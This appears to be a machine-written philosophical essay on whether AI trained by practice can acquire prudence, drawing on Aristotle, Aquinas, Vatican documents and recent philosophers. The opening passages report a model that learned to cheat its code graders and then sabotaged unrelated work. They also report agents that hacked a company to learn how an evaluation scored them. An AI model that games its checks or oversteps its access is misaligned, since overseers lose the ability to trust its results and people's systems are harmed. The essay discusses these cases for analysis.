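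These results show that practice can spread a fault beyond the task in which the learner acquired it. Aristotle thought that people become unjust by practice, just as they become bad lyre players. The percentages don't measure how often ordinary training would have such effects, because the researchers supplied the cheats and picked tasks that allowed them.

The team also tried telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. It still cheated more than 99 per cent of the time, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The same sort of cheating earned rewards in both cases, but the model learned something different about how to behave in general. Similarly, a boy who learns to hit people in a boxing ring, under a coach who has explained the rules, learns something different from a boy who finds that hitting people gets him what he wants. Consequences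 don't fully determine what a learner takes from them, and a teacher's explanation can make a large difference. This counts in favour of docility even for those who learn by acting.

Concern with scores can also shape what programs do outside training experiments. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face mainly to understand how an evaluation scored them.

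### The prudent robber

Aquinas's account of false prudence helps explain why more practice may not correct such faults. In Question 47 (in English on the New Advent website), he says that a person with false prudence pursues something that is good "not in truth but in appearance". A passing mark for code that doesn't work fits this description.

Aquinas also holds that prudence finds the means to ends it doesn't set. Natural reason supplies those ends, and the moral virtues incline a person towards them. A robber who learns from each arrest will plan his next robbery better, but he need not learn from his successes or failures that robbery is wrong. Reinforcement learning has a similar division. The developers' reward defines success, and the model learns through practice how to achieve it. If the reward is mistaken, further practice tends to make the model better at the wrong thing.

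Aquinas thinks that false prudence exists only in sinners, such as the robber, whose desires are disordered. If a language model has no desires, it can have false prudence only by analogy, and "cleverness", which can serve good or evil ends, might be a better word. But cleverness alone doesn't explain the Anthropic results well, because a programmer who had merely found a way to fool one grader would have no reason to sabotage other work. The change in the model looks more like a change of character, whether or not it involved anything we should call desire.

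### Arguments from engagement with the world

Several writers deny that language models can be wise because of how the models relate to the world. In *Can we Expect AI to be Wise?*, Peschl, Wagenender and colleagues discuss wisdom in general, which is broader than prudence. They argue that a language model has access to the world only through representations that people have already made, such as documents and images, and that its words have "borrowed" meaning because people gave them meaning through their own dealings with things. A wise person, by contrast, acts on the world with a body and lets the world change him in return. They call this two-way relationship resonance, a term from the sociologist Hartmut Rosa.

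Part of this argument relies on the model never having acted, and reinforcement learning weakens that part. A model that runs a program and sees it crash has learned something that wasn't in any document. Critics could reply that the model's contact with the world is still indirect, because an error message is text that somebody designed. That reply is harder to make about a robot that tries to screw in a table leg and drops it. The argument therefore applies better to a model that has only read than to every machine that learns.

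Another part of the argument is that the machine has nothing at stake. Peschl and colleagues draw on a school of cognitive science that treats thinking as the activity of a living organism trying to survive. On this view, things have meaning for an animal because some will feed it and others will kill it. Neither a reward nor a robot's body obviously gives things this kind of meaning for a machine, since a robot can break without having had anything to lose. But it is uncertain how much this matters to prudence. A trustee can manage another family's money prudently with none of his own at risk, although he is alive and has probably suffered losses in the past.

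The researchers also surveyed people about resonance. The 144 who completed the survey mentioned nature, empathy and belonging, among other things. Their answers help show what people mean by resonance, but the survey described the concept to them and didn't test whether a person needs resonance to be wise.

AI and Faith's *The Impossibility of Neutral Wisdom* puts the objection about desire more bluntly. Its author, Joshua-Paul Rebelo, the founder of a Christian AI assistant, says that an AI system has no character and "does not care about outcomes". He gives little argument for this, and even if he is right, the system could still act and receive feedback. Rebelo adds that when someone acts on a machine's advice, that person remains responsible. In Aquinas's terms, the machine may contribute to counsel, but the person still has to command.

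### The Vatican's documents

Two Vatican departments published *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence, in January 2025. They accept that machines can learn in some sense, but argue that this differs fundamentally from human development, which is shaped by bodily experience, emotions and relationships. They say that only human beings are truly moral agents, who decide freely and accept responsibility for the consequences, and that only human beings can listen to conscience and discern with prudence.

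The note combines arguments that can succeed or fail separately. The point about bodily experience concerns how people learn, and it would be weaker against a robot that learned by handling things. The point about responsibility requires an agent that can accept the result of its action as its own. Williams's driver does something close to this, although he wasn't at fault. Suffering afterwards isn't enough, since a dog can suffer for what it has done without being answerable for it. The point about conscience concerns right desire and the knowledge of what is good. A reward can't settle it, because someone has to judge whether the reward itself is good.

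In *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical on protecting the human person in the age of AI, Leo XIV (2026) bases the distinction on what human beings are called to rather than on what machines can do. He says that human beings always transcend their achievements and "any possible technical simulation" because they are called to a fullness of life, which they find in relationships and in giving themselves to others (quoted in USCCB, *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*, 2026).

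According to this claim, even a machine that acted perfectly would be a simulation, so better training couldn't refute it. The claim fits the Catholic belief that a baptized child can have infused prudence before she has done anything, since a person's standing before God doesn't depend on performance. But someone who doesn't believe in this calling has less reason to accept the claim. It is also a claim about human dignity, so a person could accept it and still think that a machine might deliberate well about a treaty.

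### Judgment that nobody can write down

The philosophers Groff and Symons concede more to machines in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*. They distinguish full moral virtue, which includes prudence, from the good habits that a well-brought-up adolescent might have. They grant for the sake of argument that a machine could reach the second, which they call "nice teenager level" morality. The machine would lack the feelings that go with good habits in people, but it could respond to most situations as a person with those habits would.

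Groff and Symons deny that a learning system could become prudent, because prudence includes knowing when to break a rule and what to do instead. They argue that such a system can act only on patterns in its training examples or on rules that people have given it. Suppose a hospital wants a system to respect individual patients and also to distribute scarce treatment fairly. Developers could train it on examples of each principle, but when the two conflicted, it would need some further basis for choosing between them. A third set of examples might provide one, but the judgments in that set might conflict with something else, and the problem would return. In another example, a person has promised to water a colleague's geraniums and then gets a chance to see his own favourite band, which would mean a night away. Groff and Symons expect a machine to insist on keeping the promise, as an adolescent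 might.

Their argument doesn't depend on whether a machine acts or has anything at stake, so it doesn't favour learning by doing over learning by watching. If they are right, a machine that had practised for a thousand years and suffered for every mistake would still lack prudence, because it would still be generalizing.

Groff and Symons's argument has some weaknesses as an account of reinforcement learning. They say that learning systems tend to conform to what is normal in their training data. This fits behavior cloning better than AlphaGo Zero, which trained without human games. Developers also train language models on people's judgments of whole answers. An answer that is kind but not quite honest still gets a single score, which ranks kindness against honesty in that case without anyone having written a rule for it. Groff and Symons could reply that the ranking only reflects what the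 judges happened to prefer. That is a fair objection to the ranking's correctness, but people also learn to rank principles partly from the preferences of those who raise them.

The deeper disagreement is about what prudence is. Groff and Symons hold that it is a power whose exercise can't be described as a regular sequence of causes and responses, even a probabilistic one. They acknowledge that anyone who accepts this must reject the common view that regular sequences are fundamental to causation. A reader who thinks the human brain works by such sequences will conclude either that people aren't prudent in this sense or that the definition is too strict.

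The Italian philosopher Mario De Caro starts from a premise similar to Groff and Symons's but reaches almost the opposite conclusion. In an abstract in the University of Gdańsk's conference booklet *Phronesis in Theory & Practice* (2025), he accepts that moral judgment should respond to the details of each situation and not to general principles. Groff and Symons take this as a reason why training can't produce prudence. De Caro is optimistic because modern systems learn from particular cases instead of following rules that programmers wrote. The premise alone doesn't settle the disagreement, which also depends on whether what a network learns from cases is flexible enough for new ones.

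### Virtue as a set of functions

De Caro treats prudence as a set of four skills: moral perception, moral deliberation, moral motivation and the regulation of emotion. Since AI doesn't have emotions, at least yet, he proposes to build artificial wisdom on the first three. This functional account defines a virtue by what it enables an agent to do. On this account, a machine that performed the functions well enough would have at least part of the virtue, whatever it was made of.

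Motivation is the difficult item on De Caro's list. A clever villain could have perception and deliberation, so motivation has to supply the right desire. De Caro acknowledges that his model of prudence still needs defending and that training machines in this way raises computational problems, but his abstract doesn't explain how a system without emotions would be motivated. A functionalist could answer that motivation is whatever reliably directs the other skills towards good ends, but most followers of Aristotle would also want the agent to take pleasure in acting well.

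Jakob Stenseke, a philosopher at Lund University, has built simple agents using a functional approach. His *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons* (2022) describes a simulated world in which agents must cross dangerous bridges to find food. An agent that falls into the water drowns unless another takes the risk of saving it, and hungry agents can ask others for food. Each agent has dispositions that correspond to virtues such as courage and generosity. It adjusts these dispositions according to how its actions turn out, and can also copy a more successful agent as an exemplar. The agents learned to deal with problems of cooperation.

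These agents act, face the results and can die in the simulation, so the design at least imitates real stakes. They also learn by watching. But what an agent learns depends on what Stenseke tells it to count as flourishing, which could be its own supply of energy or the praise and blame it receives. The simulation therefore shows that practice and imitation can produce dispositions that serve an end somebody has supplied, but not that agents can discover the right end from their own results.

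Someone might reply that people also get their first ends from others. Parents praise a child for sharing long before she sees any point in it. In another abstract from the University of Gdańsk booklet, James Brown describes how such motives might become a person's own. He uses a psychological scale that begins with behaving well for rewards or to avoid sanctions, then to avoid guilt or to feel worthy. Further along, a person values the behaviour itself, and in the end it fits with the rest of who the person is.

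A functionalist can use this scale without deciding what a machine feels. If good behaviour depends only on reward, it should weaken where the reward has never applied. MacDiarmid's model behaved well in conversations, where it had received safety training, but not in tasks where it could act. By this test it was still at the beginning of the scale, and a functionalist has as much reason as Aquinas to say that it lacked virtue. If a model behaved well in every kind of task, including ones its developers had never rewarded, the functionalist would have to count this as evidence of virtue, but a follower of Aristotle could still ask whether it acted well for the sake of acting well.

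Brown also argues that a person can't judge between two conflicting virtues until he values the behaviour typical of each. If so, the hospital example may depend on desire after all. A system that cared about neither respect nor fairness would have nothing to weigh, however many examples it had seen or however often it had practised.
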